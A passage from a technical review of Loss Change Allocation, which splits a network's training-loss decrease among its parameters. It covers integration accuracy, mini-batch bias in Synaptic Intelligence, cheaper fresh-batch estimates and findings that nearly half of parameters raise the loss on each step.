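An accurate integration rule computes the shares correctly for the zigzag path, but much of that path is back-and-forth movement between the valley walls. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes full-batch training as a smooth curve, the central flow, plus an oscillation around it that averages to zero. Most of the gradient at the points the optimiser visits drives the oscillation and cancels over time. The loss never rises along the central flow, and its rate of change there is the sum over parameters of slope times speed, the same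 sum that LCA splits.

The average loss at the points the optimiser visits exceeds the loss on the central flow by the total variance of the oscillation divided by η. A drop in the training curve can therefore come from progress along the valley or from smaller swings across it, and LCA on the zigzag path combines the two. Computing shares along the central flow instead would leave out the large entries of opposite sign that oscillating parameters build up. Those shares would add up to the change in the central flow's loss, which is not the loss people usually plot.

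The theory can't yet replace the measured path. It covers only full-batch training, and its derivation is informal. It becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows, and some of its other errors seem to be more common with cross-entropy.

### The measured errors

Lan and colleagues compared the first-order approximation with Simpson's rule on nine training set-ups, averaging three runs of each. The MNIST networks classify handwritten digits, and the CIFAR networks classify small photographs. FC is the three-layer digit classifier, and the others are convolutional networks. A negative total error means the estimated final loss was too low.

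| Network and optimiser | Total error, first-order | Total error, Simpson | Average error per step, first-order (nats) | Average error per step, Simpson (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST–FC, SGD without momentum | −4,250% | −0.27% | 0.1140 | 0.0000611 |
| MNIST–FC, SGD | −171% | 0.001% | 0.0046 | 0.0000029 |
| MNIST–FC, Adam | −75% | 0.004% | 0.0020 | 0.0000023 |
| MNIST–LeNet, SGD | −275% | 0.019% | 0.0084 | 0.0000035 |
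| MNIST–LeNet, Adam | −499% | 0.026% | 0.0150 | 0.0000023 |
| CIFAR–ResNet, SGD | −1,190% | 0.035% | 0.0102 | 0.0000137 |
| CIFAR–ResNet, Adam | −924% | 0.054% | 0.0079 | 0.0000107 |
| CIFAR–AllCNN, SGD | −1,372% | 0.137% | 0.0066 | 0.0000045 |
| CIFAR–AllCNN, Adam | −973% | 0.075% | 0.0048 | 0.0000028 |

In the first row, the first-order approximation overestimates the fall in loss by a factor of more than 43. That run used a learning rate of 0.5, ten times the rate used for the same network with momentum.

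The first-order errors hardly cancel. In the first row, their absolute values average 0.114 nats over 880 steps, for a total of about 100 nats. The loss of a classifier that starts out guessing among ten digits can fall by only about 2.3 nats, so the net error of 4,250% is about 98 nats. Nearly all the errors must therefore have the same sign. Lan and colleagues attribute this to curvature that is mostly positive along the path, which fits the upward-curving parabolas that Mutschler and Zell found.

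The errors from Simpson's rule partly cancel across steps, which makes its totals look a little more accurate than its individual steps. For the ResNet trained with SGD, the average absolute error is 0.0000137 nats per step, which adds up to about 0.07 nats over 5,000 steps. Because errors of opposite sign cancel, the error in the total is only about 0.001 nats.

When Simpson's rule wasn't accurate enough, Lan and colleagues repeatedly halved the segments until the shares on each step added up to within 0.001 nats of the measured change in loss. They also required the error accumulated by the end of training to be below 1%. The per-step limit is quite loose. If a network's loss falls by 2.3 nats over 5,000 steps, it falls by less than 0.0005 nats per step on average, so an error within the limit could exceed the typical net change. The average errors in the table are far smaller than the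 limit, so its looseness matters only for unusual steps.

They also tried the trapezoid, midpoint and Boole rules and found that Simpson worked best for the same amount of computation, though they give no figures for the others. Simpson's advantage over the trapezoid rule is what one would expect if slopes bend noticeably within a step. Its advantage over Boole could come from the kinks. (The cost of each full gradient is the main obstacle to using any of these rules on larger networks.)

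### How a step's curvature is divided

On a quadratic loss, each slope changes steadily along the segment. Write Δᵢ for the movement of parameter i, gᵢ for its slope at the start, and Hᵢⱼ for the entries of the Hessian. At a fraction s of the way along, the slope for parameter i is gᵢ + s Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ. The average of s from 0 to 1 is ½, so:

share of i = gᵢΔᵢ + ½HᵢᵢΔᵢ² + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ

The first term is the first-order approximation. The second comes from the parameter's own curvature, and the third from its interactions with other parameters. In the total change in loss, the interaction between i and j appears once, as HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ. Half of it goes to i and half to j, regardless of how far each moved. The trapezoid, midpoint and Simpson rules all give this result exactly.

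The loss a² + ab + b² shows how the terms combine. At a = 1 and b = 0, its slopes with respect to a and b are 2 and 1, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.2 moves a by −0.4 and b by −0.2.

| | Slope × movement | Own curvature | Half of the interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.80 | +0.16 | +0.04 | −0.60 |
| b | −0.20 | +0.04 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Sum | −1.00 | +0.20 | +0.08 | −0.72 |

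The loss does fall by 0.72, from 1 to 0.28. The interaction reduces *a*'s share by a twentieth of its first-order value and *b*'s by a fifth.

The equal split comes from the convention of treating each step as a straight segment. Higher-degree terms don't always divide equally. If the loss contains x²y and both parameters start from zero, x gets two thirds of that term and y gets one third.

The convention of splitting interactions equally matters more at the edge of stability than this small example suggests. Along a direction where ηλ is 2, the curvature terms are as large as the first-order terms and cancel them. The sharpest directions generally combine many weights, so much of that curvature comes from interactions between weights, and the equal split determines a substantial part of each weight's share.

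### What a correct total leaves unchecked

Completeness provides a useful test of the shares, which is to compare their sum with the measured change in loss. But this gives only one equation per step, so for the ResNet it constrains the sum of 273,066 shares without constraining any individual share.

A rule can pass the test even when every share is wrong. Suppose the loss is 1 + a³ − b³ and both weights move from 0 to 1. The loss starts and ends at 1, so the shares should sum to 0. The true shares are +1 for a and −1 for b. The first-order approximation gives 0 and 0, because both slopes are zero at the start, and the trapezoid rule gives +1.5 and −1.5. Both pairs have the correct sum. Among the rules that take less compute, only Simpson's rule gets the individual shares right.

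Something similar can happen at the edge of stability. In Cohen and colleagues' expansion around the central flow, each parameter's slope contains a term proportional to the squared distance from the valley floor. If the weights cross from a distance x on one side to a distance x on the other, the squared distance averages x²/3 over the crossing. The trapezoid rule uses only the endpoints and gives x², which is three times too high. The midpoint rule gives zero, and Simpson's rule gives the correct value. If the loss along the crossing is an exact parabola, these errors add up to zero across the parameters, so the test would not detect them. The errors reverse sign when the weights cross back, so they distort single steps more than totals over a run.

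Rescaling the first-order shares so that their sum matches the measured change doesn't help either. For example, if two weights don't interact and each has a first-order share of −1, with ηλ equal to 0.1 for the first and 1.9 for the second, their true shares are −0.95 and −0.05. Rescaling gives each weight −0.5, which has the right sum even though the first weight accounts for 95% of the decrease.

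A better test is to compute each share twice, with Simpson's rule on the whole segment and on its two halves, and compare the results parameter by parameter or layer by layer. Lan and colleagues' criterion for halving a segment uses only the total. For smooth losses, a fifteenth of the difference between the two results estimates the error remaining after halving well. In the θ⁶ example the results differ by 0.445, and a fifteenth of that is 0.030, which equals the actual error. The test needs four new gradients per step, but one could run it on a sample of steps.

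### Widely spaced checkpoints

Researchers who study a model after training often have only its saved checkpoints, which can be thousands of steps apart. Treating the gap between two checkpoints as one long segment causes two errors. The first is the quadrature error, which grows quickly with the length of the segment. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a second-order term between consecutive checkpoints because they split the loss along directions of high curvature, where that term could outweigh the first-order one. Taking the gradient at more points along the segment can also reduce the quadrature error.

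The second error arises because the optimiser did not follow the segment. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) found that, in seven models, the loss falls smoothly along a straight line from the initial parameters to the final ones. Integrating along such a line may need few points, and the shares would add up to the right total. But the same experiments showed that SGD strays from the line between its two ends, so the shares would be for a path that the optimiser never took. Correcting this requires more closely spaced checkpoints, because extra points on the line would still measure the wrong path.

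## The cost of the full-dataset gradient and cheaper estimates

The movement factor in a share needs no extra computation, because the optimiser computes it anyway, but the average slope factor needs a lot. If the training set is N mini-batches long, one full gradient takes about N times as much computation as an ordinary training step, and Simpson's rule needs two full gradients per step.

For the digit classifier that Lan and colleagues trained, one pass over the data takes 220 steps. Measuring one step with Simpson's rule therefore takes about as much computation as 440 training steps. The table gives their figures for four networks, and multiplying by the number of steps gives the totals for a run.

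| Network | Parameters | Steps | Gradient time per step, one GPU | Gradient time per run | Storage per step | Storage per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST–FC | 84,060 | 880 | 0.4 s | 6 minutes | 0.3 MB | 0.26 GB |
| MNIST–LeNet | 808,970 | 880 | 2.4 s | 35 minutes | 3.5 MB | 3.1 GB |
| CIFAR–ResNet | 273,066 | 5,000 | 18–20 s | 25–28 hours | 1.2 MB | 6 GB |
| CIFAR–AllCNN | 1,371,658 | 5,000 | 36–42 s | 50–58 hours | 6 MB | 30 GB |

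Lan and colleagues split the gradient calculations across four GPUs, which reduces the running time but not the total computation. The ResNet takes about eight times as long per step as LeNet, despite having a third as many parameters, because its convolutional layers apply each weight at many positions in the image. Storage is easier to predict because each share takes about four bytes.

Language models often pass through their training data only about once, so the run has about N steps and a single full gradient takes as much compute as the entire run. Measuring every step of a 100,000-step run would multiply its compute by at least 100,000. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the shares for one step would also fill about 28 GB. Adding up the shares within each layer before saving them solves the storage problem but doesn't reduce the compute needed for the gradients.

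### Why the update's own mini-batch gives the wrong answer

Training already computes a mini-batch gradient at every step to update the parameters. Multiplying this gradient by the movement gives the same-batch estimate of a share. This estimate is biased because the movement and the gradient contain the same random error, and the product of an error with itself does not average out to zero.

In the earlier example, a weight moved from 0.50 to 0.48 on a mini-batch gradient of 0.20, and this movement raised the training-set loss by about 0.001 nats. The same-batch estimate is 0.20 × (−0.02) = −0.004, so the movement appears to have lowered the loss. Under plain SGD, every weight moves against its mini-batch gradient, so the same-batch estimate is never positive and no weight ever appears to raise the loss.

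To see the size of the error, write the mini-batch gradient for one weight as g + n, where g is the full gradient and n is noise with mean zero and variance s². Plain SGD with learning rate η moves the weight by −η(g + n). Ignoring curvature, and counting a reduction in loss as positive:

true reduction = ηg(g + n), which averages ηg²

same-batch estimate = η(g + n)², which averages η(g² + s²)

If g is 0.1 and s is 1, the true average is 0.01 per unit of learning rate, but the estimate averages 1.01, which is 101 times as large. A second weight with the same noise and a slope of zero would get an average estimate of 1.00. The two estimates differ by only 1%, even though only the first weight lowers the training-set loss.

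The same-batch estimate is a reasonable first-order split of the fall in loss on the mini-batch itself, rather than on the full training set. Each update fits its own examples a little better than the rest. When the mini-batches divide up the training set, their noise terms sum to zero, so the noisy part of an update lowers the loss on its own mini-batch by ηs² on average and raises the summed loss of the other mini-batches by the same amount. The same-batch estimate omits this offsetting increase.

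Larger mini-batches reduce the bias, because the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. But making the bias small can require a very large batch. If s is 1 with 256 examples, the batch needs 25,600 examples before the bias is as small as the true average of 0.01.

Adam reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With its usual settings, the latest mini-batch gradient makes up a tenth of the running average that determines the update, and the other nine tenths come from earlier mini-batches with independent noise. Suppose the slope has been 0.1 for some time. Before Adam divides by the root of the average squared gradient, the same-batch product averages 0.1 × 1.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.11, which is 11 times the correct value of 0.01.

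The division changes which weights benefit from the bias. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, derives the bias for each step under Adam as:

bias = η(1 − β₁)s² / √v

Here β₁ is the momentum setting, usually 0.9, and v is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. When noise dominates, √v is close to s, so the bias is roughly proportional to s. Ranking weights by their same-batch estimates then mostly ranks them by how noisy their gradients are. Benzing also considers the extreme case of an optimiser that divides by the average squared gradient instead of its root. The same-batch estimates would then be equal for every weight, whatever each one had contributed.

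### Synaptic Intelligence

The best-known use of the same-batch estimate is Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke and colleagues designed to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. The method assumes the old data is no longer available.

During each task, the method keeps a running sum ω for every weight. At each step it adds minus the mini-batch gradient times the movement, so ω is the estimated reduction in loss due to that weight. This needs no extra gradients. At the end of the task, the method converts ω into an importance Ω and resets the running sum to zero:

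Ω = sum over earlier tasks of ω / (D² + ξ)

D is the weight's net movement during the task, and ξ is a small constant. While the network learns the next task, the method adds a penalty to its loss:

penalty = c × sum over weights of Ω(θ − θ*)²

θ* is the value of the weight at the end of the previous task, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

If c is 1 and the constant ξ is ignored, dividing by D² makes the penalty for moving a weight all the way back equal to the amount by which it had lowered the loss. Suppose a weight moved by 0.5 during the first task and lowered the loss by 0.2. Its importance is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. If it moves all the way back during the second task, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If it moves by only 0.1, the penalty is 0.008. Without ξ, importance would be infinite for weights such as b in the earlier quadratic example, which lowered the loss but ended where it started.

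Zenke and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. By the end, accuracy on the first two tasks had fallen to chance without the penalty but only slightly with it. On six tasks that involved classifying photographs, the network with the penalty did better on all but the last.

They knew that mini-batch noise makes ω too large. With exact integrals, setting c to 1 would weight old and new tasks equally, but they noted that c usually has to be smaller to compensate for the overestimate. They used 0.1 in a test with ten sets of digits with shuffled pixels. But a single constant can only correct the error if noise inflates ω by the same factor for every weight. Here the error is largest for the weights with the noisiest gradients, so it also changes which weights the penalty protects.

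### How much of the method's success comes from the bias

Benzing separated the bias from the path integral by computing Synaptic Intelligence in three ways. The original version multiplies each movement by the gradient of the mini-batch that produced it. An unbiased version instead uses the gradient of a second, independent mini-batch. A bias-only version uses the difference between the two gradients, which cancels the full gradient and leaves only noise.

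The tests used ten shuffled-digit tasks and six photograph-classification tasks, with Adam and mini-batches of 256 examples. Benzing first checked the estimates against the full gradient. Added up over all the weights, the fresh-batch estimates almost exactly matched the sum computed with the full gradient. In the original version, the bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. (Even the unbiased sum overstated the fall in loss, because all these versions use the first-order approximation.)

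The accuracies, averaged over all tasks at the end of training, show what the bias does for the method:

| Importance measure | Shuffled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Unbiased version | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Bias-only version | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Root of Adam's average squared gradient | 97.3% | 74.1% |

Standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3 points. Removing the bias made the method worse on both sets of tasks, while keeping only the bias left its accuracy the same or slightly higher. If the method worked because of the path integral, the bias-only version should have failed, since it multiplies each movement by pure noise.

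Benzing explains this by arguing that the noise carries useful information. As the formula for Adam suggests, the biased sum is nearly proportional to √v, the square root of Adam's average squared gradient. That average approximates the Fisher information, which is the basis of an older method called elastic weight consolidation. On the shuffled digits, the correlation between the original importances and √v was almost 1. It was lower on the later photograph tasks, where a strong penalty affects the updates, but returned to nearly 1 when Benzing set the penalty to zero. The last row of the table shows that using √v directly as the importance, without a path integral, works about as well as the original method.

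If this explanation is right, large mini-batches should also hurt Synaptic Intelligence, since they contain less noise. With 2,048 examples per batch, its accuracy fell to 96.2% on the digits and 70.0% on the photographs. A measure based on squared gradients, adjusted for the larger batch, still reached 97.1% and 74.4%.

The unbiased path integral still identifies weights worth protecting, but less well than gradient noise does in these tests. In another comparison on the shuffled digits, it gave 96.3%, while penalising changes to every weight equally gave only about 88%.

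Synaptic Intelligence's success is therefore weak evidence that true shares of the loss change show which weights a network needs. Same-batch importances are also not a reliable record of which weights lowered the training-set loss. These points don't count against LCA when it uses the full gradient.

### Recent results with Synaptic Intelligence

Two studies from 2026 tested the method on harder problems. In *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) trained networks to recognise emotions from electrical recordings of brain activity, with the networks learning from one person at a time. The path integral grew as they made the mini-batches smaller. Its correlation with the variance of the gradients was 0.939 on one dataset and 0.909 on the other, as one would expect from the s² term.

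Peire and colleagues argue that noise in the recordings inflates the importances in the same way. That is plausible, but changing the batch size mainly changes the sampling noise, so the experiment does not measure how much the noise in the recordings contributes. Synaptic Intelligence reduced the accuracy lost on earlier people from 52 to 31 percentage points on the first dataset and from 30 to 19 on the second. They attribute part of this reduction to the penalised networks learning less to begin with. The method did not significantly improve results on people whose recordings the network had not yet seen. Two other importance-based methods failed in the same way, so the bias in the path integral is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure.

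Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, had a language model learn 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, then tested how many answers it still remembered. They ran every combination of four methods to measure the average effect of adding each one.

| Average effect on answers retained (percentage points) | Random symbol pairs | Fictional facts | Real questions |
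|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | +0.3 | +5.8 | +6.3 |
| Replaying examples that the previous model generates | +9.5 | +18.5 | +19.3 |
| Merging each task's update into the main weights | +5.9 | +14.9 | +20.5 |

The effect of 0.3 points is indistinguishable from zero. No single method retained more than 12.5% of the answers on any dataset. But the best combinations retained 41.8% for the fictional facts and 54.8% for the real questions, and both included Synaptic Intelligence.

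On the symbol pairs, Synaptic Intelligence worked less well when combined with merging. Zhang and colleagues train small add-on matrices for each task, and merging replaces these with newly initialised ones before the next task. The importances were computed for the old matrices, so the penalty can protect arbitrary entries in the new ones. The comparison does not include a fresh-batch version of Synaptic Intelligence, so the gains on the other two datasets could come from the path integral, from gradient noise or from both.

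### What a fresh mini-batch can measure

Lan and colleagues left open, for future work, whether a subset of the training data would suffice for LCA. Benzing suggests using fresh-batch estimates to apply LCA to larger models and datasets. Each fresh mini-batch takes about as much computation as one extra training step, whatever the size of the training set.

Its gradient is g + n′, where the noise n′ is independent of the update. Multiplying this gradient by the movement gives the correct first-order share plus an error of n′ times the movement. The estimate is unbiased because n′ averages to zero whatever the movement was, but it is often too noisy to be useful for a single weight on a single step. With g equal to 0.1 and s equal to 1, the average reduction in loss is 0.01 per unit of learning rate, while the error has a standard deviation of about 1. The estimate therefore has the wrong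 sign almost half the time, which makes counts of helping and hurting parameters unreliable.

Adding up estimates helps because the signal grows in proportion to the number of terms, while independent errors grow only with its square root. For this weight, the accumulated signal catches up with the typical error after about 10,000 steps:

| What the estimates cover | Total reduction | Typical error |
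|---|---|---|
| One weight, one step | 0.01 | 1 |
| One weight, 10,000 steps | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 weights, one step | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 weights, 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 3,200 |

The last row has an error of about 3%, which is small enough to compare layers. The calculation can underestimate the error when summing over weights, because it assumes that their errors are independent. All the weights in a layer get their noise from the same examples, so if a few unusual examples push many of them in related directions, the errors will partly add up instead of canceling. The independence assumption is safer when summing over steps, if each step uses a new mini-batch.

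This noise may be another reason Benzing's unbiased version did worse. Each shuffled-digit task lasted about 4,700 steps, fewer than the example weight would need. Momentum makes the estimates less noisy than the table suggests, but many individual importances may still have been unreliable. The bias-only version also contains random errors, but it measures a much larger quantity, so they hardly matter. Benzing's accuracy comparison doesn't include a full-gradient version, which would show whether the true path integral is a worse measure of importance or just harder to estimate.

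The weights with the largest shares may be easier to measure. On the first photograph task, Benzing found that the unbiased importances correlated strongly with √v, but the correlation depended on a few weights. Excluding the 5% of weights with the largest unbiased importances lowered it to 0.5, while the correlation for the original and bias-only versions stayed at 0.9. Benzing concludes that the gradient is stronger than the noise in a small fraction of the weights, and that noise dominates in the rest.

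### Choosing the point and the batch

A fresh mini-batch removes the sampling bias but not the error from curvature. If its gradient is evaluated at the start of the step, the estimate still has the large error of the first-order approximation. Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint instead takes no more computation, and the estimate is correct on average when the loss along the step is quadratic. Evaluating it at a uniformly random point on the segment is correct on average for any loss, because the expected slope at that point equals the average slope along the segment. However, this adds more noise when the slope changes a lot within a step.

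The mini-batch gradient from the next training step can also be used without extra computation. It is evaluated at the point where the current step ended, and its noise is nearly independent of the current movement. However, the slope at the end of a step is as misleading as the slope at the start. If a step lands exactly at the bottom of a parabola, the slope there is zero, so the estimated loss change is zero even though the loss fell. Averaging this gradient with one from a fresh mini-batch at the start of the step gives an unbiased version of the trapezoid rule and requires one extra gradient computation per step.

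When compute is limited, one can also use either a small fresh mini-batch on every step or a larger one on only some steps. Totals over a run have about the same sampling error either way, if the total number of examples is the same and the movements are of similar size. Measuring every step is then better, because it cannot miss an unusual step. Examining one particular step closely requires a larger batch, up to the full dataset.

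Another option is to use the same subset of the training set, say 1,000 examples, at every step. The shares then split the change in loss on that subset, and with an accurate quadrature rule they add up to the measured change. This restores the completeness test at every step. But the subset differs from the full training set in the same way each time, so errors in individual shares do not average out as training continues.

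Estimates from fresh mini-batches can still be tested over longer periods by measuring the training-set loss at two points a thousand steps apart, which requires no gradients, and comparing the difference with the sum of the estimated shares. A same-batch estimate would fail this test badly.

### A test on translation models

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu and colleagues applied LCA to Transformers trained to translate between German and English. At every update, they drew a new mini-batch and multiplied its gradient by the parameters' movement, which doubled the training time.

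To save storage, they averaged the results over 15 consecutive updates and over all the parameters in each group. The groups were the encoder layers (which process the source sentence), the decoder layers (which produce the translation), the word embeddings on each side (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network), and the output matrix that scores possible next words.

They checked the sampling on a set of 10,000 sentences, small enough to compute the gradient over all of it at every step, and ranked the groups by their part in the loss decrease under both methods. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.905. There were 15 groups (six encoder layers, six decoder layers and the three others), so the two methods ordered five of the 105 pairs differently.

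That agreement is good evidence that fresh mini-batches can rank large groups of parameters, but it isn't evidence about individual parameters. The "exact" computation also used the first-order approximation, so the agreement doesn't show how large the error from curvature is. That error could change the ranking if some layers have much more curvature than others.

On the full datasets, the encoder and decoder layers contributed about equally to the decrease in loss. In the encoder, the first and last layers contributed most, and in the decoder, deeper layers contributed more. (The paper's introduction gives the last encoder layer as the largest contributor and its conclusion gives the first, though the results describe both as large.) The pattern was similar when Zhu and colleagues measured the loss on test data.

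The stored values are averages per parameter. By this measure, the word embeddings contributed very little, and the output matrix contributed far less than the middle layers. But a vocabulary matrix can have several times as many parameters as a layer, so it could still account for a sizeable part of the total.

Among the embeddings, those of the most frequent words received most of the credit. Zhu and colleagues link this to the difficulty of translating rare words. But part of the result follows from their use of the average loss, since a rare word has little effect on that average however well the network learns it.

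### Language models and smaller losses

Studies of language models have mostly avoided the full gradient by measuring something smaller. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the change in loss for the whole model and writes its first-order approximation as a product of three numbers:

change in loss ≈ size of the update × size of the gradient × cosine of the angle between them

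The paper tracks these three numbers at each step for models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. They are easy to store, and from them one can tell whether a step achieved little because it was short or because it pointed in an unhelpful direction, but not which parameters were responsible.

The choice of mini-batch also affects the measured cosine between the update and the gradient. A plain SGD update points exactly opposite to the gradient of its own mini-batch, so its cosine with that gradient is always −1. If every weight has a full-dataset slope of 0.1 and the mini-batch adds independent noise with standard deviation 1, the update's cosine with the full gradient is only about −0.1.

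Another option is to change the loss. The full gradient takes a lot of compute only because the training-set loss covers so many examples, so the gradient of the loss on one example takes little. Kangaslahti and colleagues apply their split by direction to the loss on individual examples.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss on single text sequences among the layers of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. The models range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, thousands of times larger than the networks in the 2019 study. The paper uses the same integral as LCA and also separates the parts of the parameter movement due to different training sequences and to weight decay.

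They wanted to know why models can recite some training sequences word for word. For each model they took 128 sequences, half of which the final model could continue exactly for 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) when given the first 32. They then inserted the sequences into a training batch and measured how far the update from each sequence pointed in the direction that lowered that sequence's own loss.

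This effect also biases Synaptic Intelligence. An update fits its own examples better than the rest of the training set, which causes errors when splitting the training-set loss but is what studies of memorisation need to measure. In the one-billion-parameter model, the cosine between a sequence's update and the direction that lowers its loss was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised sequences that appear more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for memorised sequences that appear up to five times, and about 0.18 for sequences that were not memorised.

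The lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Eichin and colleagues tested this by intervening on a small set of parameters, mostly in lower layers, that their method had identified as influential early in training. The final model could then no longer recite the sequences, which is stronger evidence than a ranking of layers alone.

Eichin and colleagues' method takes less computation, but it simulates one update at each saved checkpoint, using a batch from the end of the training data, instead of following the actual training path. The public checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state, so the simulated updates leave out momentum and use average squared gradients estimated from other samples. The shares add up to the change in loss over each simulated update, but adding them across checkpoints does not give the change in loss over the original training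 run.

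## What the measurements showed in image classifiers

On a typical training step, almost half the parameters in the networks that Lan and colleagues measured moved in the direction that raises the training-set loss. The networks were the three-layer digit classifier (MNIST–FC), a small convolutional network for digits (LeNet), and two convolutional networks for the CIFAR-10 photographs, AllCNN and the 20-layer ResNet-20. They trained all four without learning-rate decay, weight penalties or data augmentation. They computed the shares with Simpson's rule and the full gradient, so the large errors of the first-order approximation don't explain the result.

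### How often parameters help

The table gives the percentage of parameters that helped, averaged over all steps and three runs. It excludes parameters with a share of exactly zero. These make up about a fifth of the parameters in MNIST–FC, mostly because many of its weights connect to pixels that are black in every image.

| | MNIST–FC, no momentum | MNIST–FC | LeNet | ResNet-20 | AllCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
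| SGD | 53.7% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| Adam | – | 55.8% | 51.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the share of parameters helping to reduce the loss stayed below 60% in ResNet-20 even in the early steps, when the loss was falling fastest, so training for too long is not the only reason the share is low. It is also close to half in every layer.

ResNet-20 showed no sign of parameters that reliably help or reliably hurt. The parameters that helped most often did so on 53% of steps, and those that helped least often on 48%. Chance alone would produce about the same spread. If each of the 273,066 parameters helped with probability 50.7% on each of 5,000 independent steps, the extremes would be roughly 47.5% and 54%. Real steps are not independent, so this comparison is approximate.

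### Why mini-batch noise gives a count near one half

As before, write a weight's mini-batch gradient as its slope g plus noise with standard deviation s, and suppose the noise is Gaussian. If a plain SGD step is small enough to ignore curvature, the weight helps whenever the mini-batch gradient has the same sign as g:

probability of helping = Φ(|g|/s)

Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give an equivalent formula for the probability that a mini-batch gradient has the correct sign. They use it to explain Adam, which multiplies a weight's movement by roughly 2Φ(|g|/s) − 1, so that weights whose gradients have unreliable signs move less. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z. *ZEMA* (2026) repeats this interpretation of Adam.

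| Noise relative to the slope | Helping, by the full gradient | Helping, by a fresh mini-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.1% | 73.3% |
| 10 times | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| 20 times | 52.0% | 50.1% |
| 100 times | 50.4% | 50.003% |

Noise ten times the slope in a typical weight's gradient is therefore enough to produce a count of 54%. The formula applies best to MNIST–FC without momentum, where the measured 53.7% corresponds to a ratio of about 11. A network can learn quickly with this much noise because the total over many weights grows faster than the noise.

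The last column shows why this count needs the full gradient. A fresh-batch estimate counts a movement as helping when the movement and the fresh gradient both have the correct sign or both have the wrong one. If each is correct with probability 0.54, this happens with probability 0.54² + 0.46², or 50.3%. A fresh mini-batch 100 times as large would still give only 52.7%. The same-batch estimate errs the other way and gives 100% under plain SGD. Fresh mini-batches can estimate a large layer's total share, but they hide most of the difference between 54% and 50%.

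Larger training batches raised the count, as expected from their lower noise. For ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the count stayed between 50.3% and 51.6% as Lan and colleagues varied the learning rate, momentum and batch size within ranges that trained well. With 5,000 examples per batch, a tenth of the training data, it rose to 56.2%, but the network did much worse on test images.

### Oscillation across a valley

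Noise is not the whole explanation. Momentum averages many mini-batch gradients, which should make the sign of the movement more reliable. With a momentum setting of 0.9 and a constant slope, the ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. For MNIST–FC, that would raise the count from 53.7% to about 66%, but the measured value is 57.8%. (The two runs have the same long-run step size, since the learning rate was 0.5 without momentum and 0.05 with it.)

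The missing eight points are probably due to changing slopes. In the run with momentum, a weight's slope on the full training set changed sign about once every 12 steps, so part of each update used outdated gradients.

A weight swinging back and forth across a valley in the loss would lower the loss about half the time even without noise. It lowers the loss as it moves down one side. At the bottom the slope changes sign, but momentum carries the weight up the other side, which raises the loss until the weight turns around. Lan and colleagues plotted this cycle for two weights in the last layer of ResNet-20 between steps 50 and 200. They chose the two with the largest net effects in that period, so the plots don't show how common the cycle is.

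In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, weights reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average. This is limited evidence of valleys, because momentum applied to pure Gaussian noise would make a weight reverse about once every 7.0 steps. The slope of the loss on the full training set is better evidence because it contains no sampling noise. It changed sign once every 9.5 steps, which means that either the weight had crossed its minimum or other weights had moved the minimum past it.

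Removing the sampling noise does not stop the oscillation. In their study of central flows, Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with the full gradient at every step. The weights began to oscillate around step 2,900, when the sharpness passed 2/η.

### A few large shares

Parameters that help equally often can contribute very different amounts. In one ResNet-20 run, the average share per parameter per step was −2.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats, for a total fall in loss of about 3.3 nats. At that rate, a weight would lower the loss by 0.00000036 nats in 150 steps. The more helpful of the two plotted weights lowered it by 0.00303 nats, over 8,000 times as much, and the other raised it by 0.00341 nats.

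Lan and colleagues found that the shares fit a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter below 1, which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The tails contributed about three times as much as they would under a Gaussian. Kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate, averaged 2,141 across intervals of the run, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

Some of this follows from multiplying two variable quantities. If slopes and movements were independent Gaussians, their products would have a kurtosis of 9. Most of the rest probably comes from pooling weights and steps whose shares differ greatly in typical size, since shares are large early in training and in small layers. The number of helping parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much the loss falls. A step on which 49% of parameters help can still lower the loss if their shares add up to more than the shares of those that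 hurt.

### Layers that raise the loss over a whole run

Adding up a layer's shares over a whole run should cancel most of the noise in them. In MNIST–FC and LeNet trained with SGD, every layer had a negative total, meaning it reduced the loss, and larger layers mostly contributed more. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the first and last layers had positive totals, and all the other layers had negative totals. The positive totals were consistent over ten runs, with p-values below 0.0001 for both layers.

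| Network | Layers that hurt overall |
|---|---|
| MNIST–FC, SGD | None |
| LeNet, SGD | None |
| ResNet on MNIST | Last |
| ResNet-20, SGD | First and last |
| ResNet-20, Adam | First consistently, last two inconsistently |
| AllCNN, SGD | Last |
| AllCNN, Adam | None |
| Two VGG-like convolutional networks | Several |

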